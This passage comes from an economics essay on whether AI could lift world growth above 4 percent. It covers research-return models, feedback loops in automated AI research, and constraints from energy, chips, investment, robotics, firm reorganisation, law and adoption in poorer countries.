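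If that is right, the value of s no longer matters much for human labour, because few human weak links remain. The blog predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast simulation, and attributes nearly all of the difference to different assumptions about when robots will be able to do general physical work.

The main evidence for such an early date is that AI has improved very quickly at cognitive tasks. According to the blog, this progress should carry over to physical tasks. Jones points to self-driving cars as a reason for caution. They completed a famous desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later humans still do most of the driving. A machine also has to be cheap enough, not just capable. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computing power is limited, people can keep some physical jobs indefinitely because automating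 them would cost too much, even though it is technically possible.

Rapid automation of cognitive work could produce 4 percent growth even if general-purpose robots aren't available by 2030, provided that many displaced workers find useful work elsewhere or that AI makes the remaining physical work somewhat more productive. Robots matter more for how long the faster growth could last, because the gains from automating cognitive work alone eventually run out. Even with robots, according to the blog, other weak links such as energy supply would probably replace human labour as the limit on growth.

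## When automated research could keep growth accelerating

A one-time gain in output can hold growth above 4 percent for a while, but not indefinitely. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year. The 19 percent gain that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for unlimited cognitive work could then keep growth at 4 percent for about 18 years, and a 50 percent gain for about 42. Either would easily pass a five-year test, but growth would return to 3 percent once the gain ran out.

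For growth to stay higher, technology has to keep improving faster than it does now. That could happen if AI added steadily to the world's research effort. It could also happen through a feedback loop, in which income from better technology pays for more research, which improves technology further. Most predictions of explosive growth rely on such a loop, but sustained growth of 4 percent may not need one.

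### How research effort becomes growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which links the rate of new discoveries to research effort and existing knowledge. If A is the level of technology, R is research effort and dA/dt is the improvement in technology each year, then, leaving out a constant that sets the units:

> dA/dt = R^a × A^b

The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The true value is probably lower, because research teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

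> growth of technology = R^a × A^(b−1)

If b is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If b is below 1, the same researchers achieve slower and slower growth as technology advances, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Growth then stays steady only if research effort keeps rising:

> steady growth of technology = a/(1 − b) × growth of research effort

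The ratio a/(1 − b), or r, is the return to research, meaning the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review that appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that r is about one-third. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent a year, and doubling technology takes eight times the effort.

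Raising economic growth from 3 to 4 percent and keeping it there would therefore require the annual growth rate of research effort to be three percentage points higher than it is now. Raising economic growth to 30 percent would require a rate 81 points higher. Human researchers couldn't sustain even the three-point increase for long, because the number needed would eventually exceed the entire workforce.

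AI could speed up the growth of research effort for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that world research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. But spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever, so in the long run, apart from improvements in the machines themselves, machine research can grow only about as fast as output.

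### When machines do the research

Suppose machines can do all research, but people still have to produce everything else. With a fixed population, output rises in proportion to technology. If a constant share of output goes to research, research effort also rises in proportion to technology, so A can replace R in the formula:

> growth of technology = A^a × A^(b−1) = A^(a+b−1)

Growth speeds up as technology advances if a + b is greater than 1, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of research effort then more than doubles technology, which is more than enough to double research effort again. If r is less than 1, each round of progress supports less research than the next round requires, and growth fades.

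The table shows one case in which growth fades and one in which it accelerates. In both, growth starts at 2 percent and a is 1. In the fading case b is −2, so r is one-third. In the accelerating case b is 0.5, so r is 2.

| Level of technology | Growth if r is ⅓ | Year reached | Growth if r is 2 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 75 | 2.8% | 29 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 375 | 4.0% | 50 |
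| 8 | 0.03% | 1,575 | 5.7% | 65 |

In the accelerating case, growth follows the same hyperbolic pattern as Kremer's model of population. It stays between 4 and 8 percent for 25 years, passes 30 percent in year 93 and becomes infinite in year 100. A loop that eventually leads to explosive growth could therefore first produce decades of fast but familiar growth. A stronger loop, or one that started from faster growth, would pass through the 4 to 8 percent range sooner.

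In the fading case, population growth keeps technology growing, because more people produce more output, which pays for more machine research. Technology growth then settles at r/(1 − r) times population growth, compared with r times when people do the research. The next table adds population growth of 0.8 percent a year to technology growth to get total output growth.

| Return to research, r | Long-run growth, human researchers | Long-run growth, machine researchers |
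|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 8.0% |

The growth figures for human researchers are below today's rate because they leave out catch-up by poorer countries and the rising share of people who go into research. With r at one-third, replacing every human researcher with AI barely changes long-run growth. Steady growth of 4 percent requires an r of about 0.8, and 30 percent requires about 0.97.

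The return could be higher for machines than the historical estimate for people. One study that Trammell and Korinek cite finds that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered research. Correcting for this raises the estimate of r to about 0.6, which may be a better guide to AI because a company can run many copies of its best model. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than a human brain can.

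Even if r is only one-third, growth may stay above its long-run rate for decades. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could do the work of about 10 million researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. If r is one-third and research effort rises tenfold, then grows at its old rate, technology will eventually be about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That is only a level effect, but it is enough to add one percentage point to growth for almost 80 years.

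The calculation assumes that the whole research process expands tenfold, including laboratories and test equipment as well as thinking. It also assumes that all the extra effort can be used in parallel. In some growth models it can't, because some experiments have to wait for others to finish, so extra researchers only bring growth closer to a fixed maximum rate. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this type of objection to AI research. Past data can't settle this, because Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio r, not a and b separately.

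In other models, the need for profit limits growth. A company invests in an invention because it expects to earn money before a rival's invention replaces it. If automated research makes every invention obsolete within months, companies have less reason to invest. Trammell and Korinek describe a version by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which partly automating research slows growth. Governments could pay for research that companies no longer found profitable, so this objection looks stronger against growth of 30 percent than against growth of 4 percent.

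### Automating production as well

The main model by Aghion, Jones and Jones covers the production of goods as well as ideas. In goods production, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Each time the number of human tasks halves, each remaining task has twice as many workers, and output keeps growing at a steady rate. Faster automation raises that rate but does not make it keep rising. Automation could therefore bring growth to 4 percent without an explosion. The earlier estimate that machines would have to take over 2.2 to 3.0 percent of remaining tasks a year is based on this mechanism.

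Growth can accelerate once machines also contribute to research. In a simpler version of the model, in which the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 1, let m be the machines' share of production and q their share of research. With a fixed population, the condition that Trammell and Korinek derive amounts to:

> q × r + m > 1

Better technology raises output, which now pays for more machines in production as well as more research, and those machines raise output again. If machines did all research and r were one-third, growth would accelerate once machines accounted for more than two-thirds of production. If research were fully automated but capital's share of income stayed at 42 percent, as in American private business, r would have to exceed 0.58 for growth to accelerate. That is just below the estimate of 0.6 that corrects for researchers' ability. However, an elasticity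 of 1 is optimistic because it leaves out weak links.

Automating production can raise growth a great deal even if research does not change, because extra investment adds more to output when machines have a larger share of production. The earlier factor of 1.5 for the response of investment assumed a capital share of one-third. For any share, long-run growth is:

> output growth = TFP growth/(1 − capital share) + population growth

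This gives output growth of 2.0 percent a year with the World Bank's estimate of 0.8 percent for world TFP growth, population growth of 0.8 percent and a capital share of one-third. Raising the capital share to 75 percent gives 4.0 percent. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which human labour no longer matters, capital receives 95 percent of income and the rest goes to owners of land and other natural resources. With the same TFP growth, output would grow by 16 percent a year. Growth could therefore reach 4 percent while workers still earned a quarter of all income, but explosive growth would need almost complete automation or faster research.

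Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues, like Davidson, that AI able to replace labour would remove the main limit on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They think high confidence is unjustified because there are many plausible counterarguments and no growth model is free of flaws.

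Some of those counterarguments only slightly weaken the case for 4 percent. People may prefer a human for some services even if a machine can provide them, and Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services. Such preferences could prevent capital's share from reaching 95 percent. But by the formula above, they would keep growth below 4 percent only if these services and all other remaining human work made up more than a quarter of the economy.

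In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI can do any essential work given enough computing power, and in the long run the economy grows at the same rate as computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds physical tasks that machines can't do. If these make up half the economy, its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of computing power and human labour, where human labour includes gains in workers' productivity. If human labour grows by 1 percent a year, computing power has to grow by 7 percent a year for output to grow by 4 percent, and by 59 percent for output to grow by 30 percent.

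The stock of Nvidia chips has recently grown faster than either rate, but output has not grown to match. The formula assumes that AI does all the cognitive work in the economy, while AI still does only a small part of the world's work. The averaging also depends on an elasticity of 1. With weak links, growth would increasingly follow the slower of the two rates.

GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, combines investment in computing with the automation of tasks. According to Trammell and Korinek, it implies that AI could take over nearly all research within several years and that rapid growth would follow, though they note that some of its elements are speculative. One influential assumption is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli (2026) gives as 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Using this value instead of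 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula would raise the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19 percent to about 89 percent. In a model like GATE, growth would pass 4 percent on the way to much higher rates. But the 89 percent gain alone would be enough to add a percentage point to annual growth for more than 60 years, so 4 percent growth does not depend on the rest of GATE's forecast.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how research in one industry helps research in others. For example, faster chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of research elsewhere, yet growth quickly passes 4 percent and becomes infinite within six years. Feedback through other industries and the wider economy can therefore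 make up for weak returns to research in any single field.

Not all recent models point to such a break. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to search for other jobs. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. The same gain worldwide would not close even the smallest gap to 4 percent, which is 0.7 points.

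### Whether AI research can sustain itself

A feedback loop is most likely to start in AI research, because AI can do some of the research itself and the return to research seems unusually high. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. That suggests an r above 1 for AI software. For computer chips, r may be as high as 5 if the industry has not benefited much from discoveries elsewhere.

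But AI researchers also need computers for experiments. If a laboratory gained a million tireless researchers but no extra computing power, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. They might also design much better experiments, though, and so need fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether computing can substitute for researchers. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing per researcher. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, far above 1.

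Whitfill and Wu then assumed that a discovery is useful only if researchers test it on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. Those models have grown so much that each large experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to about zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

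If computing and researchers are substitutes, progress accelerates with a fixed supply of computers when a + b is above 1, as in the earlier example. If they are strong complements, it accelerates only when b alone is above 1. That would mean even a fixed team of human researchers would make ever-faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of its research and development computing and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter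 if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI must speed up AI research for the loop to sustain itself without more computers or people. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate that r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, is about 1. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

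The available evidence suggests the actual figure is lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, which gives 9 percent per point. They think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, so the true average may be lower still. But the effect seems to be growing, and the gains from the latest few points could be much larger than the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

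Tadepalli reaches a more favourable result by separating growth in the range of research tasks AI can do from reductions in the computing it needs to do them. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. Expanding its range without improving its efficiency spreads the same computers over more tasks, so the total amount of machine work does not increase. The loop sustains itself only if the return on each kind of progress exceeds 1.

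| | Best estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a wider range of abilities | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Return on greater efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

When Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from historical data. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove almost half the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself.

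The two 2026 papers contradict each other less than their results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been with people still doing most of the research. Tadepalli asks what would happen if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent pace.

Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Tadepalli describes what is probably the same exercise, in which Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

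Automating 26 percent of research tasks is still too little to transform research, because people have to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model with GATE's elasticity, it could raise research capacity to at most 2.2 times what people achieve alone, even with unlimited computing power. If machines did 80 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 60 times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes late, when few tasks are left for people.

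Anthropic's figures also suggest slower automation than Tadepalli assumes. Tadepalli infers the pace from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, so that work should shrink by about 70 percent in six months. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude did not lead shrank by only about a quarter between February and August. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because staff may still lead work that AI could do, but the gap is a reason to treat Tadepalli's 3.45 as optimistic.

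### Why other research would speed up less

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research would not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own software, from the broad abilities that most businesses need. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times. It is much harder to check whether a new teaching method works or whether a company has chosen the right strategy.

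Progress in AI software could also come in a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a computing process that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double its speed. A spurt can also end if AI improves only some of the processes needed to train a model, because the others then limit progress.

Progress in medicine, materials and energy is also limited by how long experiments take. Researchers have to wait to see whether a drug causes harm after several years, whether a new alloy cracks under repeated strain or whether a battery still holds its charge after thousands of cycles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but it predicts smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

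Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test in patients. If AI cut the design time to zero, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast. AI could also design many more drugs at once and choose those most likely to work. This would produce more successful drugs per year only if hospitals could run more trials or fewer trials failed. Better computer simulations might eventually replace some of the testing, but researchers would first need enough real trial results to know when to trust the simulations.

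Trammell and Korinek raise the related possibility that research depends on information from ordinary economic activity, as when engineers learn how to improve power stations partly by running them. If so, a surge in automated research would soon run short of new experience to learn from, because that experience would grow only about as fast as the economy.

World growth could still reach 4 percent with slower progress in these fields. Suppose that a fifth of the world's TFP growth of 0.8 percent comes from fields where computers can test ideas. If AI made research in those fields five times as productive and all other research 1.5 times as productive, TFP growth would rise to about 1.8 percent. Once investment had responded, output growth would be about 1.4 points higher, enough to reach 4 percent from most of the starting points considered earlier. These proportions are invented, and the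 gain would shrink as spending shifted away from the fast-improving fields.

The benefits would also take time to reach the world economy. A drug that AI designed in 2027 would reach patients in 2035 if testing took eight years. Software could spread much sooner, so in its first few years, faster research would probably affect growth mainly through computing and the industries that can use it without waiting for new physical products.

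## Energy, equipment, organisations and law: the constraints that must loosen

Slow experiments are one of several obstacles between capable AI and faster growth. AI also needs electricity and chips, and somebody has to pay for them. Companies have to change how they work, robots have to take on physical jobs, and laws have to allow machines to do the work. The gains then have to reach the poorer countries that supply most of the world's growth.

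For world growth to reach 4 percent, these constraints only have to loosen enough for AI to add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year.

### Electricity, chips and data centres

AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres. When power or chips are scarce, computing costs more, so companies find fewer tasks worth automating.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand, with AI-focused data centres tripling their use.

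Even after allowing for bottlenecks, the forecast implies a large increase in computing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Five years of such improvement, with three times the electricity, would provide about 16 times as much computing, or growth of roughly 75 percent a year. In the version of Restrepo's model in which machines can do only half of the economy's work, 4 percent economic growth requires computing power to grow by only 7 percent a year.

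Energy demand may still exceed supply. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people keep moving to uses that need more energy. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

The table shows how long the main parts of a data-centre project take. The construction times are Epoch AI's, as reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) and Quartz (2026). The wait for a grid connection comes from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. The equipment figures come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of IEA findings, and *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University.

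| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| Fastest gigawatt site expected in 2026 | 12 months |
| Connecting a US power plant to the grid | 55 months, up from under 20 in 2005 |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | 5 years |
| Delivery of a transformer | 2–3 years (IEA) or 4–5 years (NYU DRI) |
| Delivery of high-end memory chips | 1–2 years |

Companies can therefore build a data centre much faster than they can get some of the equipment to power it. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough energy, and that the difficulty is connecting new power plants and data centres to the grid. Before each connection, grid operators have to study how it will change the flow of power, and they have a long backlog of these studies.

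The insurance broker Howden found that power supplied to data centres has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2 percent a year (cited in Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Data centres took only about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, so their growth uses about half of the grid's yearly expansion. If both rates continued, however, data centres would need all of the expansion by about 2030, leaving none for electric cars or new factories.

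Analysts disagree about how much this will delay construction. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, call headlines about delays "often overblown". They expect the United States to add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030, and well over half of new data centres from 2028 to get power from their own generators.

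The IEA's forecast is far lower. Its 465 extra terawatt-hours amount to an average of 53 gigawatts of additional power for the entire world over five years. Data centres don't run at full capacity all the time, but that explains only part of the difference. The IEA also expects just 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power by 2030, partly because a data centre without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. So far, construction looks closer to the IEA's forecast. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of onsite power but are building only 5.6.

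Chips are scarce too. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. This memory is a type of DRAM, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM.

Shorter waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections would show that supply was catching up. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve research note, suggests watching Korean export prices for memory chips and US semiconductor production. If spending on data centres kept rising while companies stopped starting new ones, that could be an early sign of a worsening shortage.

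### The investment that faster growth needs

An economy that grows faster needs its stock of machines, buildings and software to grow faster too. If the capital stock stays at a constant multiple of yearly output, then:

> net investment as a share of GDP = growth rate × capital-output ratio

Net investment is the investment left after replacing worn-out equipment. If capital is worth three times yearly output, growth of 3 percent requires net investment of 9 percent of GDP, and growth of 4 percent requires 12 percent. Each extra point of growth requires another 3 percent of GDP, so closing a gap of 0.7 to 1.8 points would require an extra 2.1 to 5.4 percent of GDP.

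World output is about $123 trillion at market exchange rates, so 3 percent of it is about $3.7 trillion a year. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. That would be about $700 billion, or 0.6 percent of world output.

Even that comparison is generous, because much of the spending goes on chips that soon need replacing. If the world owned computers worth 5 percent of a year's output and they lasted five years, it would have to spend 1 percent of output every year just to keep the same number. Only spending above that level adds to the capital stock.

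In the United States alone, investment is closer to what an extra point of growth would require. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Arshad cites a Brookings forecast of $10.3 trillion in US investment between 2025 and 2032, or about 4 percent of today's GDP a year. But some of this investment will replace old equipment, and some may draw money and workers away from housing or other industries.

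The money for data centres has to come from somebody's saving. Five of the largest data-centre companies were on track to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in, starting in the third quarter of 2026. They therefore increasingly depend on lenders and investors. The IEA warns that construction is sensitive to changes in market sentiment, but Epoch AI concludes from a study of Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies.

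AI could also change the capital-output ratio. The world would need less capital for the same output if AI helped factories run their machines for more hours, and more if companies replaced workers with robots. At a ratio of 4, growth of 4 percent would require net investment of 16 percent of GDP, compared with 9 percent for today's 3 percent growth at a ratio of 3.

The best sign of progress would be a rise in net investment as a share of world GDP while investment outside AI holds up, since a boom in data centres could merely displace other construction.

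### Physical work

Building power stations and wiring data centres takes welders and electricians. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labour threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. Physical tasks like these are among the weak links that limit total output when AI improves only mental work.

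Robots have started to do some factory jobs. In a trial described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. General-purpose language models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

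The second result is more informative about growth, even though the score is lower. It suggests that some of the progress in language models carries over to physical work, as forecasts of capable robots by 2030 assume. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes a building site difficult, such as worn parts and badly labelled wiring.

A success rate of 96 percent may be enough for packing, where the robot can try again, but it is much too low for long jobs in which every step matters. A robot that gets each step right 96 percent of the time would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. To finish nine in ten of these jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

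The cost of the robots themselves might not be a serious obstacle. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so one robot per hundred workers would mean 36 million robots. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost about $1.1 trillion, or just under 1 percent of a year's world output. Manufacturers would first have to build the factories to make them, and the robots would have to work reliably enough to be worth buying.

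Demonstration videos of robots don't provide the useful measures, which are how long the robots work before a person has to step in, what an hour of their work costs, and how many companies keep using them after a trial ends.

### Reorganising firms

A company can buy an AI system in a day, but it may take years to reorganise its work enough to benefit. Electricity is the standard example of this delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts running through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else unchanged, which saved relatively little.

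The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and switch off whatever they weren't using. But this required new buildings, new layouts and managers who knew how to use them. The economic historian Paul David estimated in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half around 1920.

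Computing spread faster than electricity but added less to productivity growth. The World Bank estimates that computing added about 0.5 percentage points a year in the United States, while electricity added about 0.9 in Europe. If the whole world got a boost the size of electricity's at the same time, it would lift growth above 4 percent from the OECD's forecast of 3.3 percent, but not from the World Bank's lower estimate of potential growth. In practice, countries adopt technology at different times, so the effect on average world growth is smaller in any one year but lasts longer.

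Measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). While employees redesign their work and learn new skills, statisticians count their hours but mostly don't count the improved organisation as output. Later the company produces more because of that effort, and productivity appears to jump.

Suppose a company produces 100 units a year and moves 4 percent of its staff from production to reorganising. Output falls to 96. When they return, the new methods let everyone produce 10 percent more, so output rises to 110. Productivity has risen by 10 percent, but someone who measured from the low point would find a gain of almost 15 percent.

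The 2026 figures suggest that most companies are still at an early stage of adopting AI. The table uses US Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), an OECD figure reported by Xinhua, and figures from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Measure of adoption | Share |
|---|---|
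| US businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | 25% |
| US computing and publishing firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | Over 60% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | 16% |
| Individuals who use AI intensively at work every day (OECD) | Under 10% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey) | 37% |

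Many people use AI, but few use it for much of their work. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) finds that more than two-thirds of American firms with AI use it for only a few functions, most often marketing, strategy and IT. McKinsey's 37 percent has not risen since the previous survey. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* also cites uneven adoption and the other investments companies need to make as reasons why gains on individual tasks hardly show in national statistics.

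The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak figures so far, but it could be used to excuse almost any disappointment, so it needs a test. If companies are building better organisations, productivity growth in the industries that use AI most should pull further ahead of the rest within a few years, and that would be the clearest sign that reorganisation was working. Soto and colleagues compared American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity growth was higher in the most exposed group, but the difference had stayed fairly steady over time.

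Companies could reorganise around AI faster than they did around electricity. An office can change how it handles invoices without replacing its building, and AI can write much of the software needed to connect it to the company's older systems. New companies can also design their work around AI from the start. But someone still has to decide who is responsible for what, and managers may resist changes that shrink their departments.

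### Law, liability and public consent

The law slows growth when it requires a person to do or approve work that a machine could do. If a doctor has to sign every prescription, the number of doctors limits the number of prescriptions, however good the machine's advice is. Uncertainty about liability can have the same effect without any such rule, because a hospital that doesn't know who will pay for an AI system's mistakes has good reason to keep a doctor in charge.

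Some of these rules are starting to change. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial, begun in October, that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Because these stages depend on the number of patients, a popular service could pass through them quickly. But the trial covers only acne in Utah, and the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

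Other procedures take a fixed amount of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency approval almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI could prepare the documents in an hour without shortening the notice period.

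Governments may also slow AI on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If companies would otherwise release a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait could stretch the interval to nine months and slow progress by a third.

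That wait would matter a great deal for a rapid feedback loop in AI research but much less for growth of 4 percent, because companies could keep using existing models, which most companies have barely begun to do. A serious accident could reduce growth more than the wait would, if it led governments to restrict the use of existing AI.

Data centres already face strong public opposition. Arshad reports that American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. In a survey last summer, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

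Part of this opposition is about money. A Cornell University study of four electricity grids, cited by Arshad, finds that data centres paid $3.1 billion of the $8.3 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. The remaining $5.1 billion is only about 1 percent of what the largest technology companies invested that year, so they could easily afford it. Paying it might win over people who worry about their electricity bills, but it would do less to persuade those who object to the noise, the use of land or AI itself.

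Fear of losing jobs could become a larger obstacle to growth. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, finds no widespread job losses from AI so far, but many workers remain worried. Growth above 4 percent would require companies to automate work faster than they do now, which would test how much disruption people are willing to accept.

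Signs that legal constraints are loosening would include shorter waits for permits, more jobs that AI may do without case-by-case approval, and clear rules on who pays for its mistakes.

### Spread to poorer countries

The IMF forecasts that emerging and developing economies will grow 4.4 percent in 2027, which would account for more than three-quarters of world growth at PPP weights. If AI did not raise growth in these economies, the advanced economies would have to roughly double their own growth to lift world growth above four percent.

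Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for AI chips and related equipment. The number of countries that account for 95% of global growth is down from 54 in April to 32, partly because of the war in the Middle East.

Even China is far behind the United States in computing. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI. The World Bank reports that emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of global data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent.

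A country can use AI without its own data centres, since a clinic in Malawi can send questions to a computer in Europe. But the country still needs electricity, internet access and people who can use the answers. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022. In the median low-income country, almost half of firms call access to electricity a major constraint, according to the World Bank's *Unlocking private investment* (2026).

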